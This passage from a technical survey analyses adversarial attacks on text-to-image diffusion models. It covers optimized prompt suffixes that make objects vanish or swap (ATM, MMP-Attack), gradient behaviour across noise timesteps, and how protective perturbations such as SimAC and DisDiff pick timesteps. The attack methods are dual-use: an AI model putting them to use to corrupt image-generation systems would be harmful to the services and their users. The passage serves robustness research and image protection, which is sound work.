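The denoiser therefore runs at every timestep the sampler visits, from pure noise to the finished picture. Du and colleagues take 100 search steps for each prompt and then draw 100 candidate prompts, generating a picture each time. With 50 denoising steps per picture, that makes 10,000 denoising steps for one prompt. They don't state how many of the 50 steps the gradient passes through. Anyone repeating the attack would need to know, because backpropagating through all 50 raises the memory problem Salman and colleagues had with image attacks.

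Du and colleagues tested one short prompt ("a photo of a" followed by the category) and one long description for each of the 1,000 categories. The last column gives the similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered prompts.

| Prompts | Method | Success | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Random changes | 79.2% | 0.69 |
| | ATM | 91.1% | 0.72 |
| Long | Random changes | 41.4% | 0.94 |
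| | ATM, 50 search steps | 68.7% | 0.97 |
| | ATM, 100 search steps | 81.2% | 0.84 |

ATM's 91.1% success rate on short prompts is less impressive given that random changes succeed on 79.2% of them. The results on long prompts are better evidence that the optimization works. ATM's default setting changes long prompts more than the random baseline does, so that comparison is slightly unfair. But with 50 search steps, ATM stays closer to the original text than the random baseline and still succeeds far more often.

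The measure of success also counts some pictures that aren't clear failures of the model. Many of the attacks on short prompts add a second object, and a classifier that must choose one label may pick the added object even when the picture shows both. On long prompts, an edit can contradict the description. In one description of a warthog, for instance, the attack changed "pig" to "rhino", so the prompt itself would partly explain a picture of a rhino. The classifier also failed to recognize 18% of the pictures generated from unaltered short prompts. Du and colleagues checked for this last problem by requiring several classifiers to miss the object, and the success rates barely changed. That check doesn't address added objects or contradictory edits.

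### How the prompts failed

Du and colleagues sorted the failures into four patterns. One involves the speed at which objects take shape, which they measured by comparing the image at each denoising step with the final one. They propose that when a prompt names two objects, the one that forms faster determines the outline and the slower one disappears. In their main example, a peafowl displaced a mountain. This happened even when they encoded the two descriptions separately and joined the results, so the text encoder could not have mixed them up. At least some failures therefore arise in the denoiser, and a loss computed only from the text encoder's output cannot directly detect them.

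In the second pattern, two objects with similar outlines merge. For example, a prompt for a silver salmon and a feather produced a feather in the shape of a salmon. To test the explanation, Du and colleagues ran the first 8 of 50 steps with the prompt for the salmon and then switched to the prompt for the feather. The result looked much like the merged picture. When they switched to a prompt for a magician instead, no magician appeared. After eight steps, the sampler is at a timestep of about 840 and the latent is still nearly all noise, so the prompt seems to settle the rough outline very early.

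The third pattern depends on words with two meanings. Adding a ball to a prompt for a bat made the model draw a baseball bat instead of the animal. Most people would read the prompt the same way, so it's hard to call this a failure. The fourth pattern depends on word order. In a description of clogs, swapping an earlier word for another noun replaced the clogs in the picture, but swapping a later word did not. For other objects the reverse was true, so the pattern is little help to a tester choosing which word to swap.

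### Optimizing embeddings and projecting them onto words

ATM only has to make an object unrecognizable. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents MMP-Attack, which has to make the model replace the object with a chosen one, such as a car with a bird. It does this by adding four words to the prompt.

Yang and colleagues start from an experiment with CLIP in which they placed four subjects (cat, dog, person and bird) in 100 sentence templates. The text embeddings grouped mainly by template, but the embeddings of the generated pictures grouped by subject. In a sample of 12 prompts, changing the subject moved the text embedding by less than 2 units, while changing the template moved it by at least 7. A string can therefore move the text embedding far without changing the object the tester cares about, which helps explain why text similarity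 is such a rough guide.

Their loss uses both kinds of embedding as targets. Let $v = f(p \oplus s)$ be the text embedding of the prompt $p$ followed by the suffix $s$. The attack solves

$$\max_s\ \cos(v, v_{\text{image}}) + \lambda \cos(v, v_{\text{text}}),$$

where $v_{\text{image}}$ is CLIP's embedding of a reference picture of a bird, and $v_{\text{text}}$ is the embedding of "a photo of bird". The two can stand side by side because CLIP puts pictures and text in the same space.

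The attacker stores one freely adjustable vector for each of the four words. Before each run of the text encoder, the program replaces every vector with the nearest embedding of a real word. This replacement has no useful gradient, so the backward pass ignores it and applies the gradient directly to the adjustable vector. This technique is called straight-through estimation.

A one-dimensional example shows why this helps. Suppose three words have embeddings 0, 1 and 3, and the adjustable value is 0.3. The encoder receives 0, the nearest embedding. If each gradient step adds 0.1 to the value, the encoder keeps receiving 0 until the value passes 0.5, and then it receives 1. Steps that are too small to change the word individually can therefore change it together. However, the gradient is computed at 0 while the update is applied to the adjustable value, so the gradient may not predict the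 effect of switching to the new word.

The search uses only complete English words and leaves out the 20 words closest to the target. Yang and colleagues tested it on every pair of original and target objects drawn from car, dog, person, bird and knife, with 100 pictures for each of the 20 pairs. An attack succeeds if an object detector finds the target but not the original object.

| Suffix | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
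|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Method of Zhuang and colleagues, adapted | 14.2% | 5.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion, adapted | 43.2% | 29.9% |
| MMP-Attack | 81.8% | 86.4% |

The comparison somewhat favors MMP-Attack, since Yang and colleagues had to adapt both rival methods to a task neither was designed for. Still, the margin is large, and the attack takes little compute. Like Zhuang and colleagues, they use the denoiser only to generate test pictures, so the optimization involves no timesteps.

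Some suffixes contain obvious hints. When the target was a car, for example, the search found a make of car that the filter had missed. That explains why a car appeared in the picture, but not why the bird was missing. Other suffixes are stranger. One turned a car into a bird, although none of its four words produced a bird when used alone.

The suffixes also work outside the conditions they were optimized for. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a suffix built for one original object succeeded with the other three between 34% and 99% of the time, depending on the pair. Suffixes built on version 1.4 worked on version 2.1, which has a different CLIP model, in 50.4% of pictures, and those built on version 2.1 worked on version 1.4 in 66.8%.

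The best value of $\lambda$ was about 0.1, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the image target matters more than the text target. That doesn't quite follow, because the two similarities are on different scales. In their results, the average similarity between a picture and a matching text never exceeds 0.27, while the similarity between two texts can reach nearly 1. A small $\lambda$ may partly just correct for this difference in scale.

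### Newer text encoders

All of these attacks were designed for models that encode the prompt only with CLIP. *i1* (2026) describes a later shift from CLIP to T5, a language model trained only on text, and *GRAN-TED* (2025) reports that recent image models increasingly replace or supplement both with large language models. According to *TEA* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large combines two CLIP encoders with a large T5 model. FLUX.1-dev, another open model, uses T5 to encode each token of the prompt and CLIP only for a single summary vector.

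This should make the older attacks weaker. On FLUX.1-dev, a suffix optimized against CLIP is sure to affect only the summary vector, and it may or may not disturb T5 as well. An attacker can add T5 to the loss, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues averaged over the two encoders of SDXL, but T5 has no matching image encoder, so MMP-Attack's image target has no equivalent there. The search also takes more compute. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) lists 4.7 billion parameters for the T5 encoder and 354 million for a large CLIP one. ATM's loss would carry over more easily because it is computed from the finished picture, whatever encoder the model uses.

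Recent measurements on newer models mostly test ordinary rewording rather than optimized attacks. Rewording is worth testing separately because people don't normally type odd symbols in the middle of a word, as *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) points out. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) edited prompts without changing their meaning and compared CLIP scores before and after. The average fell from 33.44 to 32.58 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and from 32.05 to 32.00 for FLUX-1.1-Pro, and rose from 32.97 to 33.16 for OpenAI's DALL-E 3. These changes are smaller than the drop of about four points that a single well-chosen character caused in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but they don't show that the newer models are more robust, because the edits weren't chosen to do damage.

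The same benchmark gives each model a robustness score, which is 100% minus the average relative change in CLIP score. Its text describes a higher score as a sign of greater sensitivity, but the formula implies the opposite. FLUX-1.1-Pro scored 94.73%, so the typical prompt's CLIP score moved by about 5% in one direction or the other, even though the average over all prompts hardly moved. The rises and falls must nearly cancel, but chance differences between two runs would be expected to produce the same pattern.

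Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *MetaLogic*, report much worse results with a stricter test. They write pairs of logically equivalent prompts, such as "a cat and a dog" and "a dog and a cat", and use an object detector to check whether the two pictures contain the same objects in the same numbers and, if the prompt specifies positions, in the same positions. The pictures did not match for 59% of pairs on FLUX.1-dev and 71% on DALL-E 3. But many of the prompts are convoluted sentences with double negatives or repeated alternatives. For plain "and" prompts, the rate on FLUX.1-dev was 21%. Some of these mismatches would probably occur even with identical prompts, since a model can draw one cat on one run and two on the next.

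Fixing the starting noise removes this source of variation. *PromptSMC* (2026) fixes it for three image models and shows that paraphrases of the same prompt still produce noticeably different pictures. Its evidence consists of examples, which show that wording alone matters but not how often it changes what the picture contains. To measure that, a tester could run each wording on the same set of starting noises and count how often the requested object is missing.

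## Measuring how the gradient changes with the noise level

An attack that uses the denoiser's loss needs a timestep for every gradient it computes. The gradient can be large at one timestep and almost zero at another, and part of this variation follows from the noising equation alone.

### What the noising equation implies

Suppose the program adds noise to the attacked image, as it does in SDEdit and in customization. Leaving out the encoder, the gradient of the noise-prediction loss with respect to the latent is

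$$\nabla_z L = 2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;J^{T}(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon),$$

where $J$ is the denoiser's Jacobian. The factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ appears because the noising equation shrinks the image, along with any perturbation, before the denoiser receives it. There is no such factor when an inpainting model receives the image through extra input channels.

The error $\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon$ also tends to shrink at high timesteps. By the exchange rate given earlier, the loss equals the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) times the squared error in the reconstructed latent:

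$$L = \text{SNR}_t\,\|\hat z - z\|^2 .$$

When the input is nearly all noise, the denoiser can predict the noise well with little information about the picture. If latent values have a variance of 1, even a denoiser whose estimate of the picture is always the average latent has a loss of only about $\text{SNR}_t$ per value.

Stable Diffusion doesn't use the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues. Its $\beta$ runs from 0.00085 to 0.012, and the square root of $\beta$ rises linearly. Working it out gives:

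| Timestep | Weight on the image, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 8.5 |
| 300 | 0.77 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 700 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 999 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

The image and the noise have equal weight at about $t=350$, compared with $t=260$ on the older schedule. At the last timestep, the image has about ten times the weight it has on the older schedule.

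At high noise, the guess $\hat z$ hardly reacts to a small perturbation. Treating it as constant and differentiating the second formula gives

$$\nabla_z L \approx 2\,\text{SNR}_t\,(z-\hat z).$$

This gradient is small, and its direction isn't very useful. Following it amplifies the existing differences between the picture and the model's estimate, which raises the loss without changing the estimate.

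### Coarse structure and fine detail

The gradient falls at different rates for coarse shapes (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, measured the strength of each in the latents of generated images. Coarse shapes were much stronger than fine detail, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so noise obscures fine detail first.

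An idealized case shows what this does to the gradient. Treat the latent as a sum of independent patterns, each with a strength drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $v$. Let the denoiser be ideal, so that it outputs the average of all the noise values that could have produced its input. The typical (root-mean-square) gradient for one pattern is then

$$\frac{2\bar\alpha_t\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,v}}{(\bar\alpha_t v+1-\bar\alpha_t)^{3/2}} .$$

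Each noise draw gives a different gradient. The sign from a single draw matches the sign of the average over all draws with probability

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{v\,\text{SNR}_t}} .$$

The table uses $v=0.01$ for fine detail and $v=10$ for coarse structure. These values are arbitrary, so only the pattern matters.

| Timestep | Fine detail: size | Fine detail: sign agrees | Coarse structure: size | Coarse structure: sign agrees |
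|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 91% | 0.07 | 53% |
| 500 | 0.08 | 98% | 0.23 | 65% |
| 800 | 0.008 | 99% | 0.15 | 82% |
| 999 | 0.001 | over 99% | 0.03 | 93% |

Fine detail dominates the gradient at $t=100$, and coarse structure dominates from $t=500$ upward, with a peak near $t=600$. At $t=100$, the sign of the coarse gradient is nearly random because the denoiser reconstructs coarse structure almost perfectly, and the small remaining error depends mostly on the noise draw. At $t=999$, the gradients are tiny but their signs are reliable. A real denoiser's own errors could easily outweigh such small values.

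### What researchers measured

Wang, Tan and colleagues recorded the image gradients of the Anti-DreamBooth attack at each timestep. The number of entries with an absolute value below $10^{-10}$ rises sharply in the later part of the timestep range. The maximum, mean and median absolute gradients all fall as the timestep $t$ increases, and some gradients at high timesteps are exactly zero.

The noise schedule explains why the gradient shrinks, but probably not why entries become zero. In the idealized case, the dominant part of the gradient falls about fifty-fold between $t=100$ and $t=999$. The mean absolute gradient that Wang, Tan and colleagues report for Anti-DreamBooth is $3.4\times10^{-6}$, more than 30,000 times their threshold, so a fifty-fold drop would leave most entries well above it. Low-precision arithmetic could explain the zeros, since the common 16-bit format fp16 rounds values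 with magnitude below about $3\times10^{-8}$ to zero. A protector can test this by repeating the computation in 32-bit precision, or by multiplying the loss by a large positive constant before backpropagation, which doesn't change the sign of any gradient entry.

Wang, Tan and colleagues found that adding their method, SimAC, raised the mean absolute gradient 3.7-fold, to $1.2\times10^{-5}$. They attribute the increase to avoiding high timesteps, but SimAC also adds a second loss term that contributes to the gradient, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the timestep.

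To explain why the gradients vanish, Wang, Tan and colleagues reconstructed photographs from noisy latents and compared the results with the originals, frequency by frequency. The differences were mostly in fine detail for timesteps between 0 and 100, and mostly in coarse structure for those between 700 and 800. Adversarial perturbations consist mainly of fine detail, so the researchers conclude that a perturbation can hardly affect what the model is working on at high timesteps.

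The conclusion is plausible, but the reconstruction errors are weak evidence for it. Losing all the fine detail adds little to the total error because fine detail has so little strength. Coarse errors would therefore dominate at $t=750$ regardless of how the denoiser reacted to a fine perturbation. The gradients are better evidence because they measure that reaction directly.

Li and colleagues call the gradients at low and high timesteps complementary because, in their example pictures, those at low timesteps look like noise and those at high timesteps show details of the image. The formula $2\,\text{SNR}_t\,(z-\hat z)$ predicts the details at high timesteps, since $z-\hat z$ is the picture minus a vague guess at it. Tang and colleagues add that gradients at neighbouring timesteps are correlated. Two nearby timesteps should therefore add less information than two distant ones.

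Li and colleagues also computed the gradient at $t=700$ with ten different noise draws, and it changed irregularly from one draw to the next. This is consistent with the idealized case, in which a single draw at $t=700$ gives the correct sign of a coarse pattern only about three times in four. But they present only pictures, without statistics, so we can't tell from them how often the signs agree in a real model.

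The link between the keyword for a person and that person's face also changes with the timestep. Liu, An and colleagues plotted the keyword's cross-attention map and found that at high timesteps it shifts towards parts of the picture unrelated to identity. A gradient from those timesteps may therefore do little to hide who the person is, even if it reliably raises the loss.

### When a small gradient does harm

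PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient changes a pixel as much as a large one does. If the gradient is exactly zero, it has no sign and the pixel does not change. When the signs of small gradients are mostly noise, PGD takes full-sized steps in random directions, which can undo the progress of earlier steps.

If the gradient at a timestep is small, a step in the direction of its sign hardly raises the loss there, even when the sign is reliable. The pixels still move by the full step, which may lower the loss at another timestep where the gradient is larger.

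The size of a gradient matters most when an attack adds gradients before taking the sign. Suppose a pixel has a gradient of 0.5 at $t=100$ and −0.01 at $t=800$. The sum is 0.49, so the pixel moves as it would have without the second timestep. Rescaling the gradients before adding them avoids this, but it amplifies any noise in the small one.

To steady the signs, Li and colleagues draw the noise once for each image and reuse it in every iteration. With AdvDM at edit strength 0.3, this raised LPIPS from 0.416 to 0.429 and FID from 84.71 to 94.36. Both measures also rose at the two weaker edit strengths. However, the gains at strength 0.3 could be due to chance, because both are smaller than the gaps between AdvDM and its mathematically equivalent two-part version.

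Fixing the noise also risks fitting the perturbation to that one draw, while an editor or customizer will use others. Averaging the gradient over several draws would avoid this, but each draw requires another call to the denoiser.

A protector can measure the gradient's size and reliability separately on a surrogate model. They could compute the gradient for 30 noise draws at each of, say, 20 timesteps, and record its average size, the share of exact zeros, and how often two draws give a pixel the same sign. Agreement near 50% means a single draw is useless at that timestep.

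The measurements still need to be compared with how someone will use the picture. For example, an edit at strength 0.3 starts the sampler at about $t=300$, so it never reaches the noise level of a gradient measured at $t=700$.

Customization trains the model at every noise level, but the model doesn't necessarily learn most where the image gradient is largest. How much a training picture changes the model depends on the gradient with respect to the weights. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) plots the size of this gradient for several diffusion models. Each model has a range of timesteps where the gradient is much larger, but the range differs between models. A protector who considers only the image gradient could therefore concentrate on noise levels where the model learns little during fine-tuning.

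### Does the prompt's gradient follow the same curve?

The prompt doesn't pass through the noising equation, so its gradient has no factor of $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$:

$$\nabla_c L = 2\Big(\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta}{\partial c}\Big)^{T}(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon) = 2\,\text{SNR}_t\Big(\frac{\partial\hat z}{\partial c}\Big)^{T}(\hat z-z).$$

The second form still contains the SNR, which falls as $t$ increases. The gradient rises with $t$ if the prompt's effect on the guess $\hat z$ grows fast enough to outweigh the drop in SNR, and falls otherwise.

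There is good evidence that the prompt has more effect at higher noise levels. Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) found in *eDiff-I* that the denoiser attends strongly to the words at high noise, when the picture gives it little other information, and weakly at low noise. Switching to a different prompt for the last 7% of the generation steps had no visible effect, while switching for the last 30% produced a mixture of the two descriptions.

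When Balaji and colleagues switched prompts after 40% of the steps, the new prompt replaced the old one completely. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the earliest steps determine everything. Du and colleagues switched after only 8 of 50 steps, and the magician in their new prompt never appeared. Each experiment is a single example, and the two used different models. One possible explanation is that a new subject can take over late if it fits the existing outline, as the feather did in Du and colleagues' test.

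Yi and colleagues tested many more prompts. They ran a 50-step sampler and dropped the prompt partway through, so that the remaining steps used only the unconditional prediction. The table shows the average CLIP score between pictures and their prompts, over 30,000 pictures per setting.

| Steps that use the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PixArt-Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 28.2 |
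| First 30 | 30.9 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| First 20 | 30.5 | 31.1 | 19.6 |
| First 10 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 15.0 |
| None | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.6 |

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first ten steps, down to about $t=800$, account for 80% of the prompt's effect on the score, and the prompt hardly matters below $t=400$. In PixArt-Alpha, which uses a transformer as its denoiser, the prompt matters for much longer. Part of this difference comes from the sampler. With a different 25-step sampler, removing the prompt from the last 40% of PixArt-Alpha's steps lost none of its effect, but using it in only the first 20% still lost most of its effect. It is therefore fair to say that text acts early in these Stable Diffusion versions, but an attacker shouldn't assume the same timesteps for another model.

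Other studies agree on the general trend:

- *SOWing Information* (2024) used the prompt for only 100 of 1,000 steps and moved this window through the process. An early window made the picture match the text much better than a late one.
- *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) examined how well a model's internal features agree with human judgements of similarity. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, adding a prompt raised this agreement above the best value without a prompt only at higher noise levels.
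- *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) shows example runs of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in which the early steps fix the layout and the identity of objects, and later ones mainly refine texture and colour.

These studies measure the effect of including, removing or replacing a prompt. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to the prompt, and that effect could behave differently. Most of the tests also use guidance, which the noise-prediction loss leaves out.

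Two studies measured gradients with respect to the text, and they found different relationships between gradient size and noise level. In *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for word changes that would make the finished image match a description better or worse. Backpropagating through all 50 steps would have taken about 750 GB of memory, so they ran the sampler to an intermediate step, computed a CLIP loss on the estimated clean image and backpropagated through one denoiser call. The gradient was largest in the middle of denoising, smaller near the highest noise level and smallest near the end.

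Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, instead found that the gradient generally grows with the noise and peaks at the highest level. They generated many pictures from one prompt with SDXL and a faster version of it. They then added noise to one picture and computed how a word's embedding should change to move the guess $\hat z$ towards another picture. Larger gradients were only slightly more useful. Applying the change gave a CLIP similarity to the intended picture of 0.791 for gradients from the noisiest of 50 steps and 0.781 for those from step 36.

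The different losses probably explain the disagreement. At the highest noise, $\hat z$ is little more than a blur, and changes to it may not affect CLIP's output much, but they still affect the squared distance that Skierś and colleagues use.

Neither curve applies directly to an attack on the noise-prediction loss. Skierś and colleagues compute their loss on $\hat z$, so apart from the change of target picture, converting their gradient to the noise-prediction loss means multiplying it by the SNR. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, the SNR falls about 80-fold between $t=500$ and $t=999$, so their gradient would have to grow by more than that over the same range for the converted curve to keep rising.

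In the idealized case, suppose the prompt only sets the average strength of the coarse patterns. The loss then depends only on the difference between the image and that average, so raising the average has the same effect as lowering the image by the same amount. The prompt's gradient would therefore be as large as the image's gradient for coarse structure, and would peak near $t=600$. For a loss like that of Skierś and colleagues, the gradient in this case would keep growing up to the highest noise level, as they observed.

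If real models behave this way, attacks on the prompt work best at higher timesteps than attacks on the image, whose gradient is largest at timesteps where fine detail dominates. Measurements of how the prompt's gradient changes with the timestep under the noise-prediction loss itself are hard to find, so this difference is worth measuring before relying on it.

The prompt's gradient also needs to be checked for reliability. Wang, Liu and colleagues tried optimizing continuous embeddings directly and had trouble getting the search to converge, even on toy examples. They suspect that gradients passed back through the denoising process are too noisy. An adversarial prompt vector is also a continuous embedding, so optimizing it could run into the same problem. An attack on the noise-prediction loss may avoid some of this trouble because it needs only one denoiser call per gradient.

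### How a disturbance travels through the remaining steps

All these gradients describe a single call to the denoiser, but an edit chains many calls together. Naouali (2026), in *Cross-Time Directional Selection in Diffusion Sampling*, measured how later steps treat disturbances that arrive from earlier ones. The main experiment had four parts:

1. Add a small random disturbance at step 5 of about 50, and run the sampler to step 40.
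2. Take the resulting difference in the latent, rescale it to a fixed size, and add it to the undisturbed latent at step 40.
3. Separately, add a fresh random disturbance of the same size at step 40.
4. Run both versions to the end and compare how far each has moved from the undisturbed picture.

In one of the three models, the difference caused by the fresh disturbance shrank to 72% of its size, while the difference caused by the disturbance from step 5 grew to 163%. The study's main measure uses the angle between latents instead of their distance. By that measure, the remaining steps amplified older disturbances 1.14 to 2.35 times as much as fresh ones, depending on the model and where the disturbance began. Naouali ran 1,024 trajectories per model, and the older disturbance had the larger effect in every one.

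Much of this advantage disappeared when Naouali moved a disturbance from one picture's trajectory to another's. For disturbances from step 5 in the same model, the ratio fell from 2.35 to 1.19, even when both pictures showed the same kind of object. The late steps therefore respond most strongly to directions that earlier steps in the same run produced.

AdvDM and similar attacks compute the gradient at a low timestep by adding fresh noise to the perturbed photograph and calling the denoiser once. In a real edit, the perturbation reaches that timestep after passing through all the earlier steps, which may have changed it into one that the remaining steps amplify. A high timestep with a small gradient could therefore affect the finished picture more than the gradient suggests.

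So far, this is an extrapolation from Naouali's results. The three models generate pictures from category labels, without prompts or guidance, and the disturbances were random. An adversarial perturbation has a chosen direction and is present in the latent from the start of an edit, so the later steps may amplify it more or less than they amplified the random disturbances.

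## Choosing one timestep for each update

The simplest way to pick a timestep for a PGD update is to draw one uniformly from the whole range. AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth do this, following how diffusion models are trained. Each draw gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss.

However, PGD takes the sign of each gradient before any averaging over timesteps, which changes what uniform sampling optimizes. Suppose a pixel has a gradient of −0.5 at $t=100$ and $t=200$, and of +0.01 at $t=500$, 700 and 900. The average is −0.19, so the pixel should get darker. But all updates are the same size and three in five brighten the pixel, so it gets brighter overall. With signed steps, uniform sampling moves each pixel in the direction that its gradient has at most timesteps, even if the pixel hardly affects the loss at those timesteps.

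### SimAC: deleting the weakest timesteps

SimAC, the method of Wang, Tan and colleagues, looks for a better set of timesteps before the main attack:

1. Start with the full range of training timesteps.
2. Draw five of the remaining timesteps at random. For each, compute the gradient of the noise-prediction loss with respect to the image and add up its absolute values.
3. Take one PGD step with the gradient that has the largest sum.
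4. Delete the 40-step interval around the timestep with the smallest sum, from $t-20$ to $t+20$.
5. Repeat until about 100 timesteps remain, or for at most 50 rounds.

The main attack then draws its timesteps from those that are left.

The sum of absolute values is a good measure here because a signed step of size $a$ moves every pixel by $a$ in the direction of its gradient, and so raises the loss by about $a\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$. The search therefore ranks timesteps by how much one PGD step would raise the loss there. But the same rise in the loss can mean very different amounts of damage at different timesteps. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, it corresponds to about 200 times as much error in the estimated picture at $t=800$ as at $t=100$.

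Since the gradient mostly shrinks as $t$ grows, the highest of the five timesteps usually has the smallest gradient. If it always did, by a rough calculation more than 80% of the surviving timesteps would be below $t=100$ and nearly all of them below 200. The search also adds computation. Deleting 900 timesteps, 40 at a time, takes at least 23 rounds and 115 gradients, compared with 450 gradients for the main attack in the paper's experiments.

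Wang, Tan and colleagues prove that the deletions raise the expected absolute gradient. That is close to true by construction, and it doesn't show that a customized model will draw worse faces. Nor can the search take all the credit for the measured rise from $3.36\times10^{-6}$ to $1.23\times10^{-5}$, because SimAC also adds a feature interference term to the loss,

$$L = L_{\text{noise}} + \lambda\,\big\|f_l(x,t) - f_l(x+\delta,t)\big\|_2^2,$$

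where $f_l$ stands for the outputs of selected layers in the second half of the U-Net and $\lambda$ is 1. The term pushes the internal features of the perturbed picture away from those of the original. Wang, Tan and colleagues used layers 9 to 11, which capture mostly fine texture.

The tests of the complete method used CelebA-HQ and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The prompt in the first row was used for customization, and the other prompts were used only to generate images.

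| Prompt for generation | FDFR, Anti-DreamBooth | FDFR, with SimAC | ISM, Anti-DreamBooth | ISM, with SimAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of sks person" | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| "a dslr portrait of sks person" | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| the person looking at a mirror | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| the person at the Eiffel Tower | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The gain is by far the largest for the mirror prompt. Averaged over the four prompts, 20 rounds of surrogate training and attack with SimAC protected about as well as 50 rounds without it. Adding SimAC to AdvDM also raised FDFR for every prompt, but ISM got worse for the first two, rising from 0.32 to 0.45 on the training prompt.

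The experiments don't show how much of this comes from choosing timesteps, because Wang, Tan and colleagues never ran the search without the feature loss. They did vary the layers in that loss, and it made little difference. Layers 0 to 2, which capture coarse structure, gave an FDFR of 0.87 and an ISM of 0.28 on the training prompt, about the same as layers 9 to 11. The layer test therefore gives little support to the argument for attacking fine texture, and no experiment tests the deletion rule separately.

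### DisDiff: taking smaller steps at high timesteps

Liu, An and colleagues kept the random draws in DisDiff and changed the length of the step instead. They multiply the PGD step size by

$$h(t) = \tfrac12\Big(\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}+1\Big),$$

where $T$ is the highest timestep. With $T=1000$, the factor is 0.98 at $t=100$, 0.5 at $t=500$, 0.10 at $t=800$ and 0.02 at $t=900$. This restores some of the information about size that PGD throws away, so weak timesteps can no longer move a pixel as far as strong ones. It needs no search, but it spends compute badly. A draw of $t=900$ still requires a full pass through the denoiser and back, after which the pixels move by 2% of a normal step.

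To justify a decreasing factor, Liu, An and colleagues score each timestep and find that the score falls as the timestep rises. The score is the size of the gradient minus its entropy, with both first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The entropy is lower when the gradient is concentrated in fewer pixels. The entropy term is doubtful because they compute it after applying a softmax to the gradient. If the entries are around $10^{-6}$, as in the measurements of Wang, Tan and colleagues, the softmax output is almost perfectly even at every timestep, and 32-bit arithmetic can't resolve the differences. Unless the code first enlarges the gradients, the entropy is mostly rounding error.

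Liu, An and colleagues chose the cosine empirically. They also tried $\bar\alpha_t$ and a logarithmic curve that drops to 0.33 by $t=100$, but the cosine gave the lowest ISM. The scheduler also helped without DisDiff's attention loss, so DisDiff provides cleaner evidence than SimAC for treating timesteps differently.

The scheduler also halves the average step, because $h(t)$ averages 0.5 over uniform draws of $t$. Shorter steps can improve PGD by themselves, so a run with a constant step of half the size would separate that effect from the effect of varying the step with $t$.

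DisDiff's printed algorithm uses $t$ for both the timestep and the PGD step counter, which runs from 1 to 6. If the algorithm were followed literally, $h(t)$ would always be almost exactly 1, so the code has to draw the timestep separately.

### The mean fluctuation attack: modelling each step's vulnerability

SimAC and DisDiff both favour low timesteps. *Step Vulnerability Guided Mean Fluctuation Adversarial Attack against Conditional Diffusion Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for inpainting and super-resolution models, which receive the supplied picture as a condition at every denoising step. It finds that the best timestep to attack is about 80% of the way up the range.

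Their attack, MFA, starts from an observation about the sampler. Shifting the mean of the starting noise by 10% makes the model produce a blank image without texture. MFA therefore perturbs the condition $c$ so that the values in the predicted noise no longer average out near zero:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mu\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c+\delta)\big)\big| ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over all values. The small shifts at successive steps point the same way and accumulate.

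To decide which step to attack, Yu and colleagues combine three factors.

**Amplification.** If an attack shifts the latent by $\xi$ at step $n$ and the noise estimate stays the same, the final result shifts by $\xi/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}$. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, this multiplies the shift by 1.06 at $n=100$ and by about 5 at $n=800$. The paper writes the factor as $1/\bar\alpha_n$, but its $\bar\alpha$ is the square root of the usual one. Using the usual $\bar\alpha$ in the paper's formula would wrongly give a factor of about 27 at $n=800$. Assuming a fixed noise estimate favors the attacker, since a real denoiser reacts to the shift and may remove part of it.

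**Stability.** The denoiser predicts the noise more easily when its input is nearly all noise, so the same attack changes the prediction less at high timesteps. Yu and colleagues measured this change and fitted a straight line to it, $S(t) = 1-0.8\,t/T$.

**Transfer.** The perturbed condition reaches every step, not only the one used to compute it. Yu and colleagues computed perturbations at various steps, applied each at step $T$ and found that the effect faded with distance. Their fitted curve is

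$$\tau(t,i) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-2.08+9.2\,|t-i|/T\big)} .$$

With 1,000 steps, this gives 0.89 at the attacked step, 0.56 at 200 steps away and 0.07 at 500 steps away. The measurements cover only the effect on step $T$, so using the curve for every pair of steps is an assumption.

In the usual notation, and leaving out the constant $\xi$, the vulnerability of step $t$ is

$$v(t) = S(t)\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}}\cdot\frac{\beta_i}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}}\;\tau(t,i).$$

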